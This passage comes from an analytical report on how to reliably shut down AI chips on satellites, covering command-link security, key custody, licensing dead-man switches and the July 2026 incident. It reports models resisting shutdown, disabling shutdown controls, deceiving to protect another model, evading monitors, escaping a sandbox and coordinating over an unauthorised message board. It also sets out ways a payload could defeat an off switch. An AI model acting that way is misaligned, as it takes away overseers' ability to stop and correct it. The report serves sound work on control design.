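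Flaws in ground systems can let an attacker get around a secure radio link. At the Black Hat security conference, Olchawa and Starcik (2025), in *Burning Trashing Spacecraft Crashing*, presented vulnerabilities in widely available mission-control programs and in NASA flight software. They listed seven in one control program, four of them critical. The cybersecurity news network N2K reported that they simulated an unauthorised command that fired a satellite's thrusters, and that the software's owners had fixed the flaws before the talk. Operators who have not installed the fixes remain vulnerable.

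A malicious component inside a satellite could issue commands to other parts without using the command link. *SpyChain* (2025) tested five scenarios in which a supplier's component was malicious from the start, and found that small satellites generally lack authentication between their own parts.

None of this shows how well SpaceX or Google protects its satellites. Large companies have more money for security than a university does, and more satellites to lose. Experts at an industry conference, quoted in Via Satellite's *Multi-Orbit Networks Expand the Attack Surface, But Basic Cyber Threats Remain* (2025), thought that attacks exploiting new satellite designs were still largely theoretical and that simpler weaknesses were the present danger, a view supported by the largest known attack on a satellite network.

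### KA-SAT

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected homes and businesses to the KA-SAT satellite. The satellite itself was unharmed. Several Western governments later blamed Russia.

Viasat owns the KA-SAT network, and its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how the attackers got in through a badly configured virtual private network, which lets staff log in remotely. They then moved into the part of the network that managed the modems and sent what Viasat calls "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect. Modems went offline gradually at first, and then, from about 04:15 Universal Time, large numbers across Europe dropped off within about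 45 minutes.

Stronger authentication between the network and the modems would probably not have stopped this, because the commands came from the right place. Attackers in the control centre of an orbital data centre could also send commands from the right place. Operators can make this harder by requiring two people at separate terminals to approve any command to many satellites, or by limiting how many satellites one command can reach. Both measures would also slow a genuine emergency shutdown.

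Viasat stabilised the network within days, but restoring customers' service took longer. The company fixed some modems with over-the-air updates and replaced others, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones to distributors. The old modems had no physical damage, and a factory reset would have repaired them. Nobody can deliver a replacement or reset a computer by hand in orbit, so an off command for AI chips should cut their power without changing their software, unless the aim is to disable them permanently.

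Telecoms Tech News reported the security firm SentinelOne's finding that the attack had spilled over to 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. Enercon lost remote contact with the turbines, but they went on generating electricity automatically, much as the satellite Galaxy 15 went on transmitting.

The KA-SAT attack is also good evidence that a single management channel can disable tens of thousands of machines in about an hour. But it is little help in predicting how complete a mass shutdown would be, because the attackers may never have targeted the many modems that stayed online.

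### Who holds the keys

Leicht doubted that seizing ground stations would stop a defiant operator for long. The security standard adds another difficulty because it places the cryptography in the control centre and the satellite, and the ground station only passes messages between them. Troops who captured an antenna could stop the operator from using it, but without the keys they could not send an off command that the satellite would accept.

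| Who can authorise a shutdown | If the operator refuses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The operator alone | No outside command will work | One company's security and goodwill decide everything |
| The operator and a government, each with full command keys | The government can act | A thief can steal either copy and control the whole satellite |
| The operator, plus a government with a key for the chips' power switch only | The government can stop the chips but not steer the satellite | A thief can stop the chips too |
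| Several organisations that each hold part of a key | Enough of the others can act together | Too few may be reachable in an emergency |

Giving the government a key that works only the chips' power switch looks like the best compromise. The standard already allows different keys for different command channels, and some missions use a separate channel for hardware commands, so a designer could give the switch its own channel and key. The operator must not be able to delete that key, or a company that intended to disobey would delete it first. CCSDS advises storing recovery keys where nobody can erase or revoke them, and this key could be stored the same way. The government would also need its own antennas, or access to someone else's.

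Keys are harder to safeguard in large constellations. If every pair of satellites had its own key, 100,000 satellites would need about five billion. CCSDS considers separate keys impractical as the number of pairs grows, and mentions a common set for the whole constellation as an alternative. A shared key would also let an operator stop every satellite in view with one broadcast, but anyone who stole it could do the same. Giving each satellite its own command key limits the damage from theft, but the operator would have to send 100,000 separate commands to stop them all. Any keys for signing the chips' licences would need their own safeguards.

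### Which rules are binding

The three best-known sets of government rules do not yet oblige a private operator to secure its command link. Space Policy Directive 5, which President Trump signed in September 2020, sets out the principles that operators of American space systems should be able to keep or recover control of their spacecraft, and should protect command links with authentication or encryption. The first principle applies well to a shutdown. The second accepts either authentication or encryption, which is unfortunate given what Willbold and colleagues found on Flying Laptop. The directive tells federal agencies to promote these practices but does not itself bind companies.

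The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published more detailed guidance, including a 2022 profile for the ground systems that command satellites and a 2023 introduction for commercial operators. Both are voluntary, though a customer can write them into a contract. CCSDS standards are similarly voluntary, and the security protocol does not prescribe a particular algorithm.

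The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, would go further by making cybersecurity a legal duty for satellite operators, including foreign companies that serve European customers. The Commission's text would apply only from 2030. The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity is already binding through national laws, but for space it mainly covers ground infrastructure. That would include many control centres, where the KA-SAT attack suggests protection matters most.

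An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that governments should require cyber resilience and continuity of service for orbital data centres. Such a rule would need an exception for authorised shutdowns, because otherwise an operator could comply by making its satellites as hard as possible to turn off.

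## When the software being shut down could interfere

The backups and checks described so far protect an off command against broken equipment and outside attackers. Satellite engineers have had little reason to worry about the payload, since a camera or a television relay does not act to block the command that turns it off. A capable AI model might, because it can write and run programs, read the data around it and try another approach when something blocks the first.

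A second shutdown switch adds little protection against software that can access and disable both. Two switches that each fail once in a thousand attempts would fail together about once in a million, but only if their failures are unrelated. The payload's computer on ESA's OPS-SAT already had this kind of access, because the flight computer accepted its commands. Drills also prove less, because software that shuts down when told to in a drill may behave differently in an emergency.

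### Experiments with shutdown instructions

In the best-known experiments, from 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains that the models fetched each problem by running a command, and were told partway through that running it again would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

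The main rival explanation is that the instructions conflicted, since the researchers had asked the models to finish the problems and then announced a shutdown that would prevent it. A team at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three models once the instructions also explained how to comply, even when the models learned that a better system would replace them. Thorstad adds that this was one study of one harmless task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. He is right that it is little evidence about a catastrophe. But whoever designs an off switch does not have to settle the motive, because the chips keep running either way. An orbital data centre will nearly always have unfinished work when the off command arrives, so the same conflict could arise there.

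Newer tests find much lower rates. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents doing software work and looked at what the model did next. The model could check the request's digital signature, much as a satellite authenticates a command. In 63,000 trials with seven models, the failure rate was 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent on three sets of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent. The worst result was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B, a later model from the family that the Three-Body constellation has run in orbit.

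The signature check helped a great deal. Without it, Fable 5's failure rate rose from zero to 23 per cent on one set of tasks, and Qwen's rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent. But in the set based on real developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models treated the order as a deadline. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was nearly used up, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

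Models that stop easily can also be stopped by a fake request. When the researchers hid a fake, unsigned stop request in the data a model was reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Qwen in none. In the trials without signatures, 77 per cent of the failures were silent, meaning that the model neither stopped nor refused but kept working. An operator would learn more from a sensor measuring the computer's electrical current than from the model's reply.

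ShutdownMod gave the models no chance to tamper with the shutdown mechanism. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closer to testing whether models would do so. The researchers gave ten models seven ordinary computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In three of the tasks, the shortcut meant overriding maintenance, cost or shutdown controls. Models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), although a quarter of the runs permitted it. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the researchers forbade the shortcut and blocked the approved route. A shutdown order also leaves a model with no permitted way to finish its job.

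*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive, based on two studies. It objects that the scenarios were artificial and that in one, harmful action was the only way for a model to preserve its goal. Neither study tested slower or subtler interference, such as hiding a capability.

None of these rates applies directly to satellites. Still, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would leave 300 satellites in a constellation of 100,000 computing. The true number could be anywhere from zero to all 100,000, because identical copies of a model may respond to the same order in the same way.

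### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The models left their isolated test environment and reached the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An outside inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, summarised in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents (running copies of a model, each with its own task) had used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

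The models do not seem to have been trying to survive. OpenAI (2026) concluded in its first statement that they were fixated on finding the answers to a test. Greenblatt reports that agents recruited others to end their own runs to learn how the scoring worked. The incident is therefore poor evidence that AI systems resist being turned off. It is better evidence of how quickly operators notice trouble and of what happens when controls share infrastructure with the software they control.

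One OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know what this meant. Staff rebuilt the affected server, which happened to erase the agents' message board, but the agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs only after a security alert on 19 July. By then agents were also gaining administrator access to a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines, so they could have interfered with any off switch that relied on that cluster. OpenAI could still stop the runs, and it later deactivated and encrypted the prototype mainly responsible. Unlike the operators of a satellite, its staff could also physically reach the hardware if necessary.

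OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Its long-term aim is a fully automatic shutdown. If a satellite communicates through only one polar station, waiting for the next pass could add about an hour and a half to those 30 minutes.

Evidence from later models is mixed. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), says that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But Astra is harder to monitor, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing recent incident disclosures. If misbehaviour becomes rarer but harder to detect,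 operators will have less warning before they need to shut a system down.

Two days after OpenAI's first statement, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the technical means to shut them down fully, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The usefulness of those means depends on whether they work when the software interferes with the shutdown.

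### An off path the payload cannot reach

*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that an instruction to accept shutdown, however firm, is "only another consideration the model weighs". It also points out that a model's output does nothing until some program acts on it. On a satellite, a model can interfere only through equipment that responds to the payload, so the shutdown path must not depend on the computer it shuts down.

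Engineers can check a design against this rule with two lists. Let O be everything the off command needs, from the control centre to the switch, and let P be everything the payload can change. P has to include indirect effects. If the payload can alter a file that the flight computer loads, then everything the flight computer controls belongs in P as well. The off path is independent only if the lists have nothing in common:

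O ∩ P = ∅.

A hardware command shortens O to a few fixed circuits. Shortening P takes four separations, and each has a price.

| Separation | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payload and flight computer | The payload can send data but cannot issue commands or load software | The AI chips cannot help fly the satellite |
| Power switching | Circuits on the bus work the switch, and the payload cannot close it again | More switches, any of which could open by mistake and stop paid work |
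| Command keys | A security unit stores the keys where the payload has no connection | Extra hardware and a separate procedure for changing keys |
| Ground software | The off command has its own terminal, outside the network that AI agents use | A second system to maintain, staff and practise on |

Operators will probably resist the first separation most, because they will want to use any powerful AI chips on board to diagnose faults, plan manoeuvres and share out power. One compromise is to let the payload send suggestions, which the flight computer accepts only within fixed limits. The power switch is more of an engineering problem. A 100-kilowatt payload supplied at 100 volts draws 1,000 amps, so a designer would probably divide the load among many switches. The chips would be fully off only when every switch had opened.

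Shared parts can defeat these separations without anyone noticing. Starmind's lasers are meant to carry both its data traffic and nearly all its commands. If payload software could reconfigure the laser terminals, it could cut the command link, and the always-on radio receiver would become essential. The payload could also drain the battery that feeds the receiver by drawing too much power, so the bus needs a reserve that the payload cannot use. The reading that confirms the shutdown should come from a sensor on the bus so that the payload cannot interfere with it.

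### AI agents in the control centre

These onboard safeguards achieve little if an AI system on the ground decides whether to send the shutdown command. People cannot watch 100,000 satellites one by one, so operators will be tempted to have AI agents sort alarms, schedule contacts and prepare commands. If the agents run the same model as the satellites, a single flaw could affect both.

Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California working paper in which researchers gave seven AI models a task that would lead to the shutdown of another model. All seven acted to preserve the other model, and the researchers described models using deception and disabling shutdown controls. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class this work as a stress test with a special framing, so it is better evidence that such behaviour can happen than that it is common.

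An agent in a control centre could interfere without openly refusing, by giving an alarm a low priority, leaving some satellites off a list or reporting a success that never happened. A person who approves commands on a screen that agents fill in could miss all of these. The emergency terminal should therefore have its own satellite list and keys, and receive telemetry directly. If the operator requires two approvals for a mass command, approvals from two agents running the same model should count as only one.

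### Stopping a job that can move

Even a perfect off switch on one satellite may not stop the work the satellite was doing. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that powerful AI systems on the ground run across many machines, so "There's no single plug to pull."

In orbit, software could interfere with a shutdown without any misbehaviour by the AI. Some chips will fail every year, and an operator who cannot repair them will want software that detects a lost satellite and restarts its jobs on another. Unless someone programs it to do otherwise, that software will do the same when a government orders a satellite shut down.

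A model that takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, would take 80 seconds to copy to a neighbouring satellite over a laser link that carries 100 gigabits per second. If the neighbour already had a copy, only the details of the current job would have to move. If the operator switched satellites off one at a time, the job could keep moving to satellites that were still on.

The operator therefore has to shut down the fleet as a whole. It would first stop the scheduling software from reassigning work, then send the off command to every satellite as close to simultaneously as possible. If some satellites will be out of contact, it could send them the command early, with a set time to carry it out. The flight computer would hold the command until then, and the payload must not be able to read it, or the software could learn of the shutdown in advance. Turning off the lasers first would keep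 the job from moving to other satellites, but the chips would go on computing and the operator would lose its main route for commands.

Stopping the whole fleet also interrupts service for every customer. The operator could reduce the damage by dividing the fleet into groups that never exchange jobs, but each group would have less spare capacity. Copies outside the fleet would still be a problem. During the July incident, Hugging Face had to stop the activity on its own servers because OpenAI had no control over them.

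### Checking decisions on board

In *Glass Box at Orbit*, Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026) propose a program that checks every action an onboard AI system wants to take before the command reaches the rest of the satellite. It applies six tests. For instance, the action must leave at least half a watt of spare power, the battery must be at least a fifth full, and a manoeuvre must not raise the risk of collision above one in 10,000. Seven further rules cover sequences of events, such as staying in safe mode until recovery is confirmed. The program then approves the action, flags it and substitutes a safer one, or blocks it.

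In the paper's main example, a small satellite is three minutes from entering the Earth's shadow. Its panels produce 4.20 watts and its basic equipment uses 3.70. The AI system asks to analyse images for wildfires, which would take another 0.52 watts and leave the satellite 0.02 watts short. Glass Box postpones the job by six minutes, supposedly until the satellite is back in sunlight. But a satellite in the orbit the paper assumes spends roughly half an hour in shadow, so six minutes later it would be in the dark. The power test would presumably block the job again, but the example does not show the good timing the paper claims for it.

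Barma and colleagues also prove that checking time grows with the number of rules but not with the size of the AI model. However, one of the six tests measures the model's uncertainty by running it 20 times. This takes little computation for the tiny network in their design, which takes up at most 512 kilobytes, but would take a great deal for a large language model. They acknowledge having tested the system only in simulation, with a single satellite and fixed rules.

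A payload that works against its operator could exploit Glass Box's inputs. Glass Box reads the satellite's condition from a shared store of data, and its uncertainty test relies on the AI model itself. Software that could change either input could get a dangerous action approved. To prevent this, the checker would need its own processor and sensors, as in the separations described above. It could then, for example, keep the payload from draining the battery that the command receiver needs.

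None of the thirteen rules deals with an order from the ground to stop. An engineer could add a rule that blocked every action once such an order arrived. The AI system could then no longer fire the thrusters or turn the antennas, but its chips would keep computing until a switch cut their power.

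## Switches that turn off when permission stops arriving

If a jammer blocks an off command or the satellite's receiver has failed, the chips keep computing. The dead-man switch that Leicht suggested avoids this problem by stopping the chips when permission stops arriving. It is named after a handle in train cabs that the driver has to keep holding, because letting go applies the brakes. Operators would shut down a satellite's chips by no longer sending permission, and jamming couldn't prevent that.

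### Timers that rescue spacecraft

For decades, spacecraft have used a command-loss timer, which is similar to a dead-man switch. The timer restarts its countdown each time the spacecraft receives a command. If it reaches zero, the spacecraft starts the kind of automatic radio repairs that the ECSS standard calls for.

NASA's Voyager 2 probe shows how such a timer can go off by mistake. In April 1978, less than eight months after launch, its controllers let a week pass without sending a command. The timer ran out and the probe switched to its backup receiver, which turned out to be faulty. The main receiver failed permanently soon after the probe switched back to it, and controllers have relied on the damaged backup ever since.

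The *Voyager 30 Year Plan*, which covers the probes' journey out of the solar system, provides a stored sequence "to continue spacecraft operation" if a probe can no longer receive commands. The probe would keep working without instructions from Earth, so the timer was never meant to shut it down.

NASA has good reasons for this choice, since a Voyager that keeps running endangers nobody, while one that turned itself off after losing contact might never come back. Long silences can also be planned. In 2025 the antenna that sends commands to the Voyagers went offline for months of upgrades, and JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025) describes how engineers hurried to repair Voyager 1's thrusters first. A dead-man switch with a limit of a few weeks could have ended the mission during those upgrades.

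The 21-day timer on Galaxy 15 came closer to a dead-man switch, because it turned off the payload and left the rest of the satellite running. An orbital data centre could use a similar timer to turn off only its AI chips. If the timer triggers by mistake, the operator loses some computing time but not the satellite, and can turn the chips back on once contact returns.

A designer could put the timer either on the satellite's bus (between the solar panels and the chips) or inside the chips. The bus version is simpler, but the operator usually chooses or builds the bus, and the operator may be the company that a government needs to stop. A timer inside the chips comes from the chip maker, so it could constrain an operator who doesn't want one. Policy researchers have mostly studied the chip version because they were thinking about smuggled chips, not satellites.

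### A licence that counts clock cycles

According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should need a valid operating licence to work. Researchers call this offline licensing, because the chip checks the licence itself and needs no live connection while it works. A licence here is a signed message that lets a chip do a limited amount of computing, not a permit from the FCC or an export office.

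Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out how a chip maker could add such a system to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip's basic functions. Each licence states which chip it is for, how many clock cycles it allows and its own serial number. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. The system works in four steps:

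1. When the chip starts up, or when its allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. It permanently records the serial number and adds the permitted cycles to its allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles as it works. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

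Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an AI chip, would use them up in just under seven days.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track use fairly well. But cycles measure work rather than time, so a chip that sits idle with its clock stopped keeps its allowance and could start computing again long after the regulator had stopped issuing licences. Suncatcher's chips, which sit idle between fifteen-minute runs, might make a week's allowance last for months. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other things a chip could measure, including elapsed time and energy used. Elapsed time is the better choice for an emergency shutdown, but it needs a clock that the payload can't stop or set back.

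A chip may also have too little permanent memory for short licences. To stop an owner from using the same licence twice, Petrie would record each one in fuses that the chip can burn but never restore. He thinks existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of these to spare. With 100 fuses, one per licence, and a five-year life, each licence would have to last about 18 days. Alternatively, he suggests that the chip could send the regulator a request containing random data each time, which removes the need for a permanent record.

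An owner that planned to defy the government could also save up licences, and its chips would then run for months after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators send each chip more licences only after it provides signed proof that it has used its old ones.

The main attraction of the firmware design was how soon it could be ready. Petrie estimated that engineers could build a rough version in three months and a more robust one in six, and public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features. Its weakness is that someone with physical access to the chip could tamper with the wires that carry the count, or find some other way around the check. Anyone who stole the chip maker's signing key could also install firmware without the check.

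### Thousands of locks inside each chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed a stronger version that chip makers would have to build into new chips. It scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as sending data left or right at a junction. To free the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without breaking the operations they control. Each block works independently:

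1. It generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it will use only once, and the chip passes this to whoever authorises its use.
2. The authoriser signs the nonce with a private key and sends the result back as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If it is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
4. The allowance counts down by one with each operation.
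5. At zero, the block halts the operation it controls, and the chip can no longer compute properly.

A recorded licence won't work later, because the block will have generated a new nonce by then. The chip also holds no secret for a thief to extract, since a public key can check signatures but can't make them.

The blocks take up little room. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, so Petrie allows 40,000 for a whole block. He says ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

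His estimate of the chance that a nonce repeats contains a slip. He assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years. These factors multiply to 3.65 × 10¹² licences, but he gives 36 × 10¹². The larger figure would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number he uses elsewhere. The chance that a new nonce matches an old licence is

3.65 × 10¹² / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁶,

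which is ten times smaller than he calculated. Both numbers are so close to zero that the error makes no difference to his conclusion.

Petrie would also mix several kinds of block in each chip, in case someone breaks the cryptography that one kind uses, such as with a future quantum computer that might forge the usual signatures. One kind uses no cryptography. The authoriser keeps a copy of 10,000 secret bits stored in the block, the nonce picks out 50 of them, and a valid licence must contain those 50. Each licence reveals part of the secret, so these blocks would use monthly licences, and Petrie allows for about 100 in five years. If an attacker learned to forge every daily licence, the chip would still stop within about a month.

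Petrie describes a design but does not test it on a working chip. He acknowledges that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that leading chip makers would have to cooperate.

### How long a licence should last

A shorter licence stops an unwanted system sooner, but it also stops more satellites that have only temporarily lost contact. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. A simple model shows the trade-off for different licence lengths.

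Suppose a licence lasts T hours and the satellite renews it every r hours. Outages that prevent renewal start λ times a year and last m hours on average, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and long ones increasingly rare. When an outage starts, the licence has at least T − r hours left. The chips stop wrongly only if the outage lasts longer than that. The number of wrongful stops per satellite per year is therefore about

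λ × e^(−(T − r)/m).

If a satellite has four outages a year averaging six hours and renews a 24-hour licence every hour, it would stop wrongly 4 × e^(−23/6), or 0.087, times a year. That is about once every eleven and a half years. The table gives the results for other licence lengths.

| Licence length | Wrongful stops per satellite per year | Wrongful stops per year among 100,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|
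| 12 hours | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| 24 hours | 0.087 | 8,700 |
| 48 hours | 0.0016 | 160 |
| 72 hours | 0.00003 | 3 |
| 168 hours (one week) | 3 × 10⁻¹² | Almost none |

At these settings, every 14 hours added to the licence cuts wrongful stops by a factor of ten, but also lets a system that should be off run 14 hours longer.

With a 24-hour licence, a fleet of 100,000 satellites would have about 24 wrongful stops a day. In this model, an outage that outlasts the licence continues for another six hours on average, so each satellite loses only about half an hour of computing a year. With a three-hour licence, each would still lose only about 17 hours a year, or 0.2 per cent. If the lasers that carry renewals also carry customers' data, as SpaceX plans for Starmind, a satellite cut off from its licences couldn't have served many customers anyway.

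Shared outages are a much bigger concern. If the service that issues the licences fails, no satellite can renew, even though every laser still works. At the same rate of 0.087 a year, the whole fleet would stop together every eleven or twelve years. An operator who wants short licences therefore needs a licence service with several independent sites, and this matters more than the reliability of any one satellite's link.

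The model also greatly underestimates the shutdown rate for long licences, because real outages include rare failures that last for months, as Galaxy 15's did. If each year one satellite in a thousand loses contact for more than a week, the true rate for a one-week licence is 0.001, hundreds of millions of times the figure in the table. However, a government might want the chips on such a satellite to stop.

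The number of wrongful stops also depends on how often the satellite can renew its licence. A satellite that relies on a single ground station near the equator might have to wait about twelve hours between renewals. With a 24-hour licence, its wrongful stops would rise from 0.087 to 0.54 a year. A satellite with a working laser network could renew every few minutes.

A one-week licence could let a dangerous system keep running for a long time. If one had been issued on the day OpenAI's agents began using their second message board in July 2026, it might not have expired before they stopped using the board. Even a 24-hour licence could leave a model far more than the 80 seconds it might need to copy itself to another satellite. A dead-man switch would be best used as a backup to the off command, for satellites the command fails to reach. A day seems a sensible licence length for that purpose,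 provided the licence service rarely fails for that long.

The formula also assumes that each renewal brings the licence back up to T hours, whereas Petrie's blocks add the new allowance to whatever is left. A satellite that received another 24 hours' worth every hour would have 23 days in reserve after one day. To prevent this, the authoriser could grant only as much as the chip had used, or the designer could cap the allowance. The cap is safer because it doesn't depend on accurate reports from the satellite.

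### What changes in orbit

Petrie wrote about chips on the ground, so any claim about how his designs would perform in orbit is an inference. The biggest advantage of orbit is that nobody can easily tamper with a chip after launch. Petrie's attacker might have a billion dollars and use a focused beam of ions to cut or rewire individual circuits. Doing that to a satellite would mean sending another spacecraft to capture it. An operator could still tamper with the chips before launch, so an inspector would have to check them and then seal the satellite or watch it until launch.

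The cheaper firmware design is more attractive in orbit, where its main weakness, physical attack, is harder to exploit. Software attacks are still possible, and the attacker might be an AI system running on the chips. Petrie's hardware blocks would resist software attacks better, since no software can change a circuit or the public key wired into it.

Restarts are more of a problem in orbit than on the ground. Both designs discard the unused allowance when the chip loses power, and high-energy particles in space can force a chip to restart. A satellite in constant contact could get a new licence within seconds, but one that depended on a single polar station would wait up to an hour and a half. Petrie's blocks without cryptography would be affected most. Monthly licences for five years use up 60 of the 100 licences he budgets for, which leaves 40 for restarts, or eight a year. If operators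 cut the chips' power between short runs, as they might on a small satellite that overheats, they could use up all 40 in a day.

Because Petrie's blocks start with an allowance of zero, chips that regained power after a flat battery, as Galaxy 15 did, would come back on but do no work until someone licensed them.

If each block had a one in 100,000 chance of failing within five years, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 10 per cent chance of losing at least one. A technician would replace that chip on the ground, but in orbit it would be lost, in addition to the third or more that Forethought already expects to fail over the same period. Designers could let a chip keep working with a few broken blocks, but an attacker could then disable that many without stopping it. Using fewer blocks is probably better, because thousands are needed mainly to defeat physical attacks.

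Fewer blocks would also make renewal easier. Suppose a 100-kilowatt satellite has 100 chips with 10,000 blocks each, and each block needs its own 512-bit signature, a common size. One renewal would mean sending the satellite 512 million bits. A laser link of 100 gigabits a second could send them in about five thousandths of a second, but a backup radio working at 1,000 bits a second would need almost six days. A satellite with broken lasers would run out of permission long before then, even though its operator could still send it commands.

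Engineers could shrink the message by combining all the nonces into one short code that the authoriser signs once. Each block would then need extra circuits to check that the code included its own nonce. The authoriser would also no longer see how many blocks it was licensing, so the satellite might pass on nonces from chips that should be off.

Some licensing schemes would slow a chip down when its licence expired instead of halting it. O'Gara and colleagues include this option. It may suit a company that wants customers to pay for full speed, but it would be a poor way to shut down a large fleet, because 100,000 satellites running at a tenth of their speed could still do the work of 10,000 at full speed.

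### Who holds the licence keys

A licence key lets its holder keep chips running, or stop them by refusing to sign. Someone who stole the key could keep chips running against a government's wishes, but couldn't use it to turn anyone's chips off. A stolen key for an off command would let the thief do that.

The worst accident would be losing the licence key altogether, because no chip that depended on it could run again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted copies in several places and storing them in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without revealing the key. He also suggests different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft or loss would not affect them all. This is especially important in orbit, because nobody can change a public key that is wired into a chip.

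In his earlier paper, Petrie proposed that several regulators, or some fraction of them such as two-thirds, should sign each licence. He thought chip makers could deliver licences through their existing servers but should not decide who gets one, because refusing a licence might bring them bad publicity.

Requiring more signatures to renew a licence makes the chips easier to stop but renewal less reliable. If three organisations are each reachable 99 per cent of the time, their failures are unrelated and all three must sign, renewal works 97 per cent of the time and any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. If two signatures are enough, renewal works 99.97 per cent of the time, but stopping the chips takes two refusals. Requiring more signatures on an off command, by contrast, makes the chips harder to stop. A government that feared a captured or unreachable partner would want few signatures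 on an off command and many on a licence, while one that feared abuse of the switch would want the opposite.

For a constellation of 100,000 satellites, with 100 chips on each and 10,000 blocks per chip, hourly renewal would take about 28 million signatures a second. If one security module produced 20,000 a second, the licence service would need about 1,400 modules, each holding a copy of the key or part of it. This is another reason to use fewer blocks or to let one signature cover many blocks.

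No person could approve renewals at that rate, so a server would have to send them automatically. But a server that renews licences until someone stops it will keep the chips running if the people in charge are dead, locked out or unaware of the problem. The server is a true dead-man switch only if it needs fresh approval from a person, perhaps once a day, to keep renewing licences. Neither the satellite operator nor its AI agents should control the server, since they could keep issuing licences after a government had ordered the chips off.

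### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, whose chips would matter most, has opposed kill switches. In August 2025 the company said that its chips do not have them and should not, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia's statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that building them in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because a single flaw could disable a great many computers. Nvidia's chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as data centres. The company compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

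Nvidia also points to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read the messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws. The best known, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The Clipper Chip is therefore good evidence that a government mechanism may not work, but weaker evidence that hackers will take it over.

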